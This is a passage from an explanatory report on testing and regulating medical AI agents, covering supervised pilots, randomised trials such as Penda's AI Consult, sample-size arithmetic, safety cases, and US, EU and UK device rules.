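| 500 acne patients | 0.6% | 39% |
| 250 renewals in one group of medicines | 1.2% | 22% |
| 3,000 patients, for comparison | 0.1% | 95% |

Even after 500 patients, Nolla would therefore have about a 61% chance of having had no such harm. Sampling prescriptions afterwards finds these harms slowly. If 1 prescription in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers read 10%, they will find an average of one harmful prescription for every 10,000 issued. On average, nine others will already have gone out before they find the first. Patients' complaints may reveal the problem sooner, which is why the state also requires review of every reported adverse event.

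The strength of the requirement to miss no hard stops depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If only 10 of 500 patients should have, an AI that misses about a quarter of such patients in the long run could still catch all ten. The company could test this with several hundred invented patients who should all be blocked. Reviewers also can't catch what the patient did not reveal. Doctors usually avoid prescribing tretinoin, one of the permitted acne treatments, during pregnancy, but if a woman does not yet know she is pregnant, a physician reading her file will approve it just as the AI did.

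A 95% agreement rate has a different weakness. It allows 25 disagreements in 500 decisions and counts a choice between two similar creams the same as a dangerous prescription. Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, reported by Deseret News (2026), has the same problem. Rating disagreements by risk, as Doctronic did in its reports to the state, is much more useful.

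The best defence of reviewing only a few hundred cases in Utah's pilots is that safety depends more on the narrow list of treatments than on the reviews. A wrong acne cream, for example, seldom does lasting damage, so the list limits harm before any case is reviewed. A few hundred reviews are enough to catch common errors, but they would be far too few for an agent that decides who should go to hospital.

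### Supervisors' attention and its cost

All these calculations assume that supervisors notice every serious event. AMIE's supervisors probably stayed alert, since seven physicians shared 100 completed conversations over about seven months, or roughly 14 each. Staying alert is harder for someone who watches 20 conversations a day. If a serious error occurs once in 1,000 conversations, that person will see one about every ten working weeks and may well have stopped expecting it by then.

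A team can measure how often reviewers and live supervisors catch errors by mixing transcripts with planted errors into the reviewers' queue and having actors rehearse dangerous conversations with the supervisors. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%, then 3,000 conversations with no reported event count as only 2,100, and the team needs about 4,300 to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. A second reviewer helps, but two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors will probably miss more together than the 9% expected if their mistakes were unrelated, because both are likely to overlook the same subtle errors.

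Live supervision is also expensive. If each conversation takes 20 minutes of a clinician's time at $100 an hour, supervising 3,000 conversations costs about $100,000, which many developers could afford. Supervising all of the example service's conversations would cost $3.3 million a month and require more than 200 full-time clinicians.

Reviewing afterwards is quicker, but the patient's fee may not pay for much of it. Doctronic charges patients $4 a renewal, according to Dinsmore. At $100 an hour, the whole fee would pay for 2.4 minutes of a physician's time. A company charging so little has a financial reason to rush its reviews or leave the first phase early, so someone outside the company should decide when it is ready to move on.

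Physicians spend some of their review time on matters that do not need a physician. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how physicians corrected AI-drafted messages. Messages that interpreted clinical information took the most time each, but scheduling corrections were so frequent that they took the most time overall. A team could give the scheduling checks to office staff and keep its physicians for the clinical ones. When the team moves to reviewing a sample, physicians should read every conversation in which the patient mentioned a warning sign and the agent advised staying at home, along with a random selection of the rest.

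## Randomised trials that measure patients' outcomes

Supervised use can show what goes wrong in real conversations, but only a comparison with similar patients who went without the agent can show whether it improves health. The Oxford trial made such a comparison, but only for decisions about invented illnesses. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, ran the most informative trial with real patients so far, testing a tool called AI Consult in 2025.

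AI Consult advises clinicians, who at Penda are mostly clinical officers with three years of medical training. As an officer fills in the electronic record, the tool sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays a coloured signal. Green means no concerns, yellow means there is a comment that the officer can ignore, and red means there is a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer makes every decision, and the patient never sees the tool.

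### Whom to randomise

If patients use the agent themselves, the simplest method is to randomise them. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a trial in which a Chinese city hospital randomised access to a chatbot when patients booked appointments, and a message encouraged them to use it before the visit. Some patients offered a chatbot will never open it, so this design measures the effect of the offer, which is usually smaller than the effect of use. Comparing the people who opened it with everyone else would bring back the differences between users and non-users that randomisation removes.

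Randomising patients works badly when clinicians learn from the tool being tested. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report that the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool, but stayed at 45–50% among those for whom it ran silently. Clinicians who used AI Consult with some patients would therefore probably give better care even to patients they saw without it, and a trial that randomised patients would underestimate the tool's effect.

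Penda randomised clinicians for this reason. Colleagues in the same clinic still talk to each other, and one clinician wrote that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Randomising whole clinics would prevent most of this spillover, but Penda has only 16 clinics, and two groups of eight could easily differ by chance in how ill their patients are.

### What the control group gets

Penda's control officers used the same electronic record with AI Consult switched off, so the trial compared the tool with ordinary care. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) instead compared two chatbots. They gave 802 American adults either an agent that prepares people for medical appointments or a chatbot with the same underlying model and minimal instructions. The agent did better on some measures, which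 suggests that its structured questions help. Because every participant was given a chatbot, the study can't show whether either version is better than writing a list of questions on paper.

A trial published in 2025 compared Therabot, a psychotherapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, with a waiting list, which is an easier comparator to beat. The 210 participants were adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, and those given Therabot used it for four weeks. Among participants with depression, scores on a symptom questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list, so more than 40% of the Therabot users' improvement would probably have happened without it.

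Comparing a treatment with a waiting list can also make the treatment look better than it is. People who expect help in a few weeks may put off looking for it elsewhere, and knowing that they are untreated may affect how they rate their own mood. The trial is good evidence that Therabot is better than waiting, but it does not show that it is better than a general chatbot, a self-help book or a therapist. Staff monitored Therabot's messages, so the result applies to a supervised service.

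### Which outcome, and for how long

A trial can succeed on its primary outcomes without measuring patients' health. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history before a specialist appointment and writes a report for the specialist. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two health centres to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go without it. Each patient then saw one of 111 specialists.

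| Primary outcome (average) | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Specialists' rating of care coordination | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patients' rating of how easy communication was | 3.99 | 3.44 |

The group that had help from staff had equivalent results, so most patients could apparently manage PreA on their own. The 76 seconds saved per patient would give a specialist who sees 50 patients a day about an extra hour. But a consultation may be shorter because the specialist already has the history, or because the specialist relies on the report and stops asking questions. Specialists could presumably tell which patients had come with a report, and this may have influenced their ratings. To find out whether patients benefited, a trial would have to measure something like missed diagnoses or recovery a month later.

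The AI Consult trial's primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events ranging from an inappropriate prescription to death. Combining these events gives the researchers more to count, but a lingering cough can count as much as a death. About 60% of the patients had infections, and two weeks is long enough to see how most infections turn out, but it is too short to show the harm from untreated high blood pressure or a missed cancer.

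Some outcome measures can make good care look bad. In Penda's first study, 7.9% of patients who had been given inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for further care, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. A patient who wants an antibiotic and rightly does not get one may try another clinic. If a trial counts that second visit as a failure, a tool that prevents needless prescriptions will look harmful. Clinicians therefore need to review why patients sought more care, without knowing which trial group each patient was in.

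### The first AI Consult study

Penda had already used an earlier version of the tool, which gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, describes a physician review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when that version was in use. Clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, so Penda rebuilt it to check every visit automatically.

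Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians then judged the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the results from March onwards, after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool.

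| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

The physicians judged the visits from notes, which AI Consult also checks. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool typically wrote about 600 characters a visit, and those without it wrote about 490. A fuller note can make the same care look better, which may be why history-taking improved most. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, while the physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that meet a language model's criteria. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to put more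 weight on the physicians' figures.

The tool's effect also depended on how Penda introduced it. In the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by only 4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians and showed each of them how often they left a red warning unresolved. Penda had also made the tool faster and revised its instructions during the first month, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from that of those changes.

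In follow-up calls about a week after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the call.

Running AI Consult silently for the control group raised an ethical problem. In one control visit, it produced several red warnings about a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The clinician could not see the warnings, and the patient died. Before running an agent silently during live care, a team should decide whether someone will see its warnings of immediate danger, given that acting on them may weaken the comparison.

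### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a larger team began enrolling patients in a trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The team randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients by 16 July 2025.

The patients and the assistants who phoned them did not know who had used the tool. Two physicians from a panel of six judged each possible treatment failure without knowing the patient's group, and a third decided if they could not agree. The assistants lost touch with only about 1% of patients, far fewer than Penda's routine calls had missed. But those 90 patients (61 in the AI group and 29 in the control group) were nearly as many as had a treatment failure in either group.

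Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the AI (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that they judged a recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

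#### How the adjusted result can point the other way

The AI group had slightly more failures, but the adjusted ratio suggests that the tool reduced them. An invented example with two clinics shows how both can be true.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 fail (3.0%) | 16 of 400 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 fail (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 fail (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 fail (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 fail (1.9%) |

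The AI cuts treatment failures by a quarter at each clinic. Its overall failure rate is still higher because most of its patients attend clinic A, where treatment fails more often with or without the AI. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion and gives an odds ratio of about 0.75.

The split between the AI and control groups also varied widely across Penda's clinics. Zimmerman had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. This probably explains the reversal, although only a count of failures at each clinic could confirm it. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. Their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each clinic's estimate had been calculated separately.

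Adjustment is the right approach here, but the team has to choose the method before seeing the results. Otherwise, researchers could pick whichever result they liked. The odds ratio is 1.08 from the raw counts, 0.77 after adjustment for clinic and officer, and 0.72 after also adjusting for details such as patients' age and diagnosis. Randomising officers separately within each clinic makes the groups more similar, but it can't make them equal if some officers see many more patients than others.

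The two versions of the result have also led to very different summaries. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the unadjusted rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. A reader who saw only one of these summaries would think even the direction of the effect was more settled than it is.

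#### What a null result allows

The interval for the odds ratio includes 1, so the trial showed neither that AI Consult reduces treatment failure nor that it has no effect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year. If the estimate applied to all of them, AI Consult would prevent 2,000 failures a year, with a range from 5,200 prevented to 400 added. At 4 cents a patient, GPT-4o would cost $16,000 a year, or $8 for each failure prevented, so even a benefit too small for this trial to detect could be well worth paying for.

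The upper end of the interval matters more for safety. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. If the team had set the margin at an odds ratio of 1.25, the upper limit of 1.08 would have fallen within it. But the team set no margin, and the result is reassuring only after adjustment. The raw counts give an interval from 0.81 to 1.43, which would be wider still if it accounted for some patients seeing the same officer.

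Deaths and hospital admissions were too rare to show whether AI Consult changed their risk. They affected 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without it, and the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94. Reviewers linked none of these events to the tool, but we can't rule out from these numbers alone that it nearly doubled the odds. The paper's abstract describes AI Consult as "safe", but the trial better supports the caution in the discussion section against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

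### Why better decisions need not change outcomes

The first study's figures imply that physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it. Yet only about 4% of the patients who answered the follow-up call were not feeling better. Most of the errors therefore had no effect that patients noticed within a week. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's account that many conditions in primary care get better on their own.

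Better notes may also have brought little change in treatment. The trial found no clear difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs or treated high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient, which more than covers the cost of the model but does not improve patients' health within two weeks.

Officers also left much of the advice unused. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

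| What the officer did | Share of red alerts |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |

The panel thought the officer's decision was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Similarly, physicians in the NOHARM study left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. Some officers may have had reasons that were not in the notes, such as a patient being unable to afford a test. Clinicians in the first study complained that the tool recommended drugs they could not get locally.

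Some control officers may have benefited from AI Consult too. Many had presumably worked at Penda during the first study, when half of the clinicians had the tool and learned to avoid triggering its warnings. A configuration error also briefly gave some control officers access during the trial. Both would make the groups more alike and hide part of any benefit.

### How many patients a trial needs

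Suppose that a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%. If it randomises patients, each group needs

7.84 × (0.020 × 0.980 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005² = 10,780

patients, or about 10,800. If it randomises clinicians, it needs more, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The correction is the same as for repeated answers to one vignette: the team multiplies the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of patients per clinician. In the Kenyan trial, each officer saw an average of about 91 of the patients analysed. With a correlation of only 0.01, the multiplier is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9. The last row of the table assumes 600 patients per clinic and the same correlation.

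| What the team randomises | Multiplier | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1 | 10,800 |
| Clinicians | 1.9 | 20,500 |
| Clinics | 7.0 | 75,400 |

Recruiting more clinicians adds much more information than recruiting more patients per clinician. At this correlation, 91 patients of one clinician provide as much information as 48 unrelated patients, and 182 provide as much as 65. One clinician's patients can never provide more information than 100 unrelated patients, however many are recruited.

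Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 9,000 patients, enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. The first study suggests that this was too optimistic. Even if treatment errors caused every treatment failure, preventing 13% of the errors should reduce failures by only about 13%, from 2.0% to 1.74%. Detecting that would take about 43,000 patients per group, before allowing for patients sharing clinicians. AI Consult could do better if it mainly prevents the most dangerous errors, as its red warnings are meant to. The trial began too soon after the first study for its planners to use that study's results.

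Poor uptake increases the number of patients a trial needs. Suppose AI Consult would halve failures from 2.0% to 1.0% if officers followed all of its advice, but they ignore some of the advice and lose half the benefit. The rate then falls only to 1.5%, and the trial needs nearly five times as many patients as it would with full uptake. Spending money before a trial to help clinicians use the tool may therefore do more good than spending it on extra patients.

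Bilal Mateen, another of the trial's researchers, estimated that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, according to Michigan Public. A trial can be smaller if it recruits patients at higher risk. If the tool cuts treatment failure among them from 10% to 7.5%, the relative improvement is the same as from 2.0% to 1.5%, but each group needs only about 2,000 patients. The result would apply mainly to similar high-risk patients, who also have the most to gain.

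Online services can recruit more easily than clinics. In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (2026) that Google would run a randomised study with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. The study, which was awaiting ethics approval, would compare conversational AI with standard practice in online care, using consenting patients from across the United States. It had apparently started by June, when Schaekermann wrote in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health* (2026) that Google had "launched a nationwide study" of AI in virtual care. Neither announcement gives the number of patients or a primary outcome, so it is unclear whether the study will measure patients' health or only how well the consultations went.

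### When models change faster than trials finish

Developers can object that a trial's results are out of date by the time they are published. When *Nature Medicine* accepted the AI Consult paper in June 2026, GPT-4o was two years old and OpenAI was previewing GPT-5.6. The trial can't show how well AI Consult would work with a newer model, which might notice problems that GPT-4o missed.

However, most of the delay came after the trial. Enrolment took 12 weeks and follow-up took another two weeks. The journal received the paper five months after enrolment ended and accepted it nearly six months after that. A team that prepares its analysis in advance and publishes a preprint could report the main result within a few months.

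A newer model would not fix some of the problems. The panel already considered 92% of the red alerts safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed fewer than 20% of them. Better advice would not help much if officers treated it the same way. A trial would also need just as many patients to detect a small change in a rare outcome.

A trial needs a plan for changes to the agent. The cleanest approach is to freeze it by keeping the exact same model version, instructions, retrieved sources and settings until the last patient has finished. Agweyu and colleagues published their full instructions and settings, including a low "temperature" (0.1), which makes a model's answers vary less. But they describe the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, although enrolment began on 22 April. Either the model changed after the trial had started or the date is wrong, perhaps a mistake for May 2024,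 when OpenAI first released GPT-4o. A team can avoid this uncertainty by saving the model's full version name with every reply.

Freezing an agent during a trial becomes hard to defend if someone finds a dangerous fault in it or the developer withdraws the model. The trial team can instead allow updates and record which version each patient used. As long as the team keeps randomising patients to both groups, it can compare each version with control patients from the same weeks. If the model changes halfway through, the team can still estimate the average effect of the service over the whole trial. An estimate for either version alone uses half as many patients, so its confidence interval is about 1.4 times as wide.

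A developer that changes the model after a trial does not have to repeat the whole trial. It can start with the written tests and reject any version that does worse than the old one. A good score does not establish that the trial's result holds for the new version, because exam scores poorly predicted how well people did in the Oxford trial. The developer should therefore also randomise some users between the old and new versions and compare what they decide and what care they seek.

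A large service could do this continuously. The 21,600 people needed to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would arrive at the example service in about a week if each had one conversation and all agreed to take part. With two weeks of follow-up, the data could be complete within a month, before most developers had replaced the model again. Following people up would be the hard part. Penda's routine calls reached only about 40% of patients, and the trial needed dedicated staff to reach nearly all of them.

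The trial plan should list which changes to the agent are minor and which start a new comparison. Correcting a clinic's telephone number is minor. A new underlying model, a different threshold for sending people to hospital, or new instructions about when to ask questions could each change what happens to patients. The team should therefore analyse patients from before and after such a change separately as well as together.

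## Deciding on release: the evidence file and the regulators

After testing, someone has to decide whether to release the agent, to whom and for what. No single test is enough for this decision, because each covers only part of the path from a symptom to a change in health. Teams can combine the results in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It includes the remaining risks and the evidence for each claim. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants, and in England the standard DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health software to write them.

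### A safety case for the example service

Suppose the example service advises adults with a new symptom on how soon to seek care. It is not for children or pregnant women. The main claim is that its users are less likely to choose too little care than they would be if they relied on their usual sources of advice. Four narrower claims support the main one, and the results given for them are invented.

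| Claim | Evidence | Weakest point | Block release if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent recognises clear emergencies when it has the facts | No misses in 300 different written cases | Many real emergencies are less clear | it misses any |
| People with emergencies make safer decisions with the agent | 15% of 250 responses chose too little care, compared with 25% of 250 in the control group | Participants were pretending to be ill, in only ten emergency scenarios | the 95% interval for the difference includes zero |
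| Advice stays safe when messages are false, hostile or distressed | Testers fixed every severe failure they found, and the estimated chance that another attempt reveals a new kind is 0.2% | Testers may have run out of ideas | a known severe failure remains |
| The agent does not seriously harm real patients | No serious event in 3,000 supervised conversations | Only about 30 were emergencies, and supervisors may have missed errors | a serious event occurs, or the agent has changed since |

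The second claim passes because the interval for the 10-point difference is about 3 to 17 points. But if the result holds in real use, people will still choose too little care in about 150 of the service's 1,000 monthly emergencies. The safety case has to report that number alongside the 250 expected without the service.

Some people may be harmed even with a net improvement of 100, for example if the agent moves 130 people from a wrong decision to a right one and 30 from right to wrong. The team should try to find out who those 30 are, since a narrower release might protect them.

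An argument that depends on all four claims is also weaker than any one of them. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%.

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who wrote it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. A company with a launch date is also tempted to assume its product is safe. It can ask a clinician outside the product team to fill in the "weakest point" column and write the case against release. The person who makes the final decision should not have a bonus that depends on the launch.

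### What study reports should contain

Outsiders can't judge a safety case if the studies behind it leave out basic details, such as which model the researchers tested. International groups of researchers have published checklists of what different kinds of study should report.

| Guideline | Kind of study | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale use in real care | How people used the advice, what went wrong, and how the system changed during the study |
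| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Language models in health care | The model's version, the prompts, and who or what scored the output |
| CHART (2025) | Chatbots that give health advice | The exact questions, the dates, whether each question began a new chat, and what counted as correct |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | The version of the AI, how staff handled poor or missing inputs, and an analysis of its errors |

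The checklists improve how studies are reported but not how they are designed, so a triage study with only four emergencies could satisfy every item. They are most useful before a study starts, when the team can still arrange to save the information it will need.

The evidence file should also list every study the team began, including those it abandoned. If an agent makes no difference and the team runs five user studies, there is about a 12% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant benefit (1 − 0.975⁵). If the file included only that study, the agent would appear to work.

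### When US law treats advice as a medical device

In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and can require evidence before they go on sale. Advice software can avoid this requirement in several ways.

One way is to advise only clinicians. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), such software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

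- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace
- it works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines
- it gives recommendations to a health professional
- it lets the professional check the reasons, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

Software that warns a doctor of a possible stroke is still a medical device, because the FDA considers that clinicians have too little time in an emergency to check the reasons for the warning. Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers is also a device.

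A developer can instead present its product as an aid to healthy living. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products, such as those that help people exercise more or manage stress. An app can claim to help users relax, but not to treat an anxiety disorder. A product also falls outside the policy if it gives treatment guidance or prompts the user to take specific clinical action. Those exclusions appear in a passage mainly about sensors, but an agent that tells a man with chest pressure to call an ambulance clearly goes beyond wellness. FDA warns that coverage by the policy does not mean a product has been shown to be safe or effective.

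The example service's best chance of avoiding review is to fall under FDA's list of functions that may be devices but that FDA chooses not to regulate for now because it considers the risk low. The list includes software that uses a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a professional, and questionnaires that recommend what type of health care facility to go to. The example service does something similar, but the list does not mention chatbots. FDA could reasonably decide that the same function carries a higher risk when a language model performs it, because the model can give advice that nobody has reviewed, whereas clinicians can check every answer that a fixed questionnaire can give.

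In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA paper leaves open which functions count as devices, and that formal policy could be months or years away. After the FDA paper's release, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way.

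*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes evidence that FDA might want. The scheme it describes rates a function on how far it directs or takes action and on how much harm a wrong output could do. An agent that sends patients to hospital would presumably rate high on harm and at least in the middle on direction. Developers would first test the finished product on standard sets of questions. They would then confirm the results, which could involve past patients' data, silent running, standardised patients or studies of new patients. But the paper does not match particular tests to levels of risk, so developers still can't tell which ones FDA would require.

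### What FDA's advisers said about mental health

FDA's outside advisers met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

The FDA asked its advisers about a hypothetical product, a chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. The advisers thought it could widen access and shorten waits. Before release, they wanted trials with a stronger comparator than a waiting list, the comparator used in the Therabot trial. They also wanted measures of patients' daily functioning and of how often the product missed safety events, and they wanted clinicians to oversee its first use.

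The advisers thought the product would be much riskier without a prescription. For people who already had a diagnosis, they would consider it only for mild depression and with evidence as strong as for supervised use. If the chatbot also made the diagnosis, they wanted close agreement with clinicians, extensive data from randomised trials, and a way for the chatbot to stop or bring in a person when the risk was high. They thought a product that diagnosed and treated several conditions by itself would be the riskiest. For children and adolescents, they wanted large trials even for prescribed use.

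This advice does not bind the FDA, and it does not cover the chatbots most people use. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools.

### The EU and the UK

Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies also depends on the purpose the maker states, including in advertising. Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An agent that decides whether someone should stay at home or go to hospital could therefore fall in class III.

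Makers of devices in these classes need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check devices. They must also submit a clinical evaluation, a documented assessment of the clinical evidence. The regulation requires a new clinical study only for class III devices and implants, with exceptions, and the study need not be randomised. The EU's AI Act will add duties on data, record keeping and human oversight for these devices, but they do not apply yet. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed easing the device rules, including Rule 11.

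Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002 based on older EU law, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU rules. Under the 2002 regulations, much advice software falls in class I. The maker declares that the software complies, then registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and no outside body reviews the evidence first. The MHRA plans to move much of this software into higher classes. Software for the National Health Service in England also has to meet DCB0129, but a company that sells an app directly to the public can generally avoid it.

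### How the stated purpose decides the tests

Suppose that a developer could describe the same software in four ways. The table gives the probable result of each in late 2026.

| What the developer says it does | United States | EU | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages sleep and exercise | No FDA review | Not a device | Not a device |
| Suggests options to doctors, with reasons, in cases that are not urgent | Not a device | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, often class I |
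| Tells patients whether to go to hospital | Device, though FDA may choose not to enforce the rules | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, often class I |
| Answers questions on any subject | Probably not a device | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |

The last row matters most, because it covers the general chatbots that hundreds of millions of people ask about their health. In 2023, the MHRA said that a general language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that one adapted for medical purposes probably is. ChatGPT Health is hard to place under that rule, because OpenAI built it for health questions but says that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. When OpenAI opened the waiting list in January 2026, it excluded the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, where people could still ask ordinary ChatGPT the same questions.

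A disclaimer does not stop people from using a chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor. Rules based on stated purpose can therefore put the heaviest burden on a small company that openly offers triage, and none on a general chatbot that gives the same advice to far more people. They also give developers a reason to avoid testing or disclosing what their products are good at. Regulators have some room to consider more than the disclaimer. Under its wellness policy, for example, FDA considers a product's interface and functions as well as its advertising.

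### Should trials be compulsory?

The main argument against compulsory trials is that people without a doctor would lose help while they wait for results. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, told FDA's advisers that mental disorders are common and access to care is limited, and warned against rigid rules such as making these products prescription-only. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, argued that existing rules deal with the main risks of low-risk wellness tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

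Supporters of compulsory trials doubt that developers can keep low-risk uses separate from dangerous ones. Diana Zuckerman, president of the research group NCHR, told the advisers that vulnerable users may move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Slingshot's own data support her, since about 1% of the Ash conversations it randomly sampled involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At that rate, a wellness app with 100,000 conversations a month would have about 1,000 such conversations. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen said that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later.

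When trials aren't required, the public ends up testing the product. Users have not agreed to take part in an experiment, and without a control group, researchers learn little from what happens to them. FDA's advisers also worried that underserved people would get care from a bot while others got it from a person. Lack of access to care is a good reason to release an agent that helps, but it isn't evidence that the agent helps.

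The harm from delaying release depends on how long the trial takes. If the example service prevents 100 poor decisions a month, a year's delay would leave 1,200 unprevented. If it causes 50 a month, a year of untested release would lead to 600. Once the agent has passed the earlier tests, the team could give a random half of its users access for one month. In the first case, the trial would leave about 50 poor decisions unprevented, and in the second it would cause about 25. Each group would include about 500 emergencies, so following up half of them would be enough to detect a fall in poor decisions from 25% to 15%. The team would have to identify emergencies in the same way in both groups, which is harder when one group never uses the agent. Even so, a large service can't easily argue that a trial of people's decisions would take too long. That argument is stronger for a company with few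 users, or for anyone who would need to measure deaths.

The FDA is considering accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has in practice been reluctant to make that trade for other devices. Zuckerman doubts that an understaffed FDA could monitor products that keep changing.

The compromise also makes it more important to decide who is responsible for harm. Jacobson said that developers should be primarily accountable when a tool directly causes harm. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups are asking FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance. But Abrams warned that companies could use FDA's authorisation as a shield against people who were harmed. Authorisation based on weaker evidence should not also make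 it harder for injured patients to sue.

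## Monitoring the agent after release

Monitoring uses the agent's everyday conversations to check whether it still performs as it did in testing and to find harms too rare for a trial to detect.

### Why performance changes

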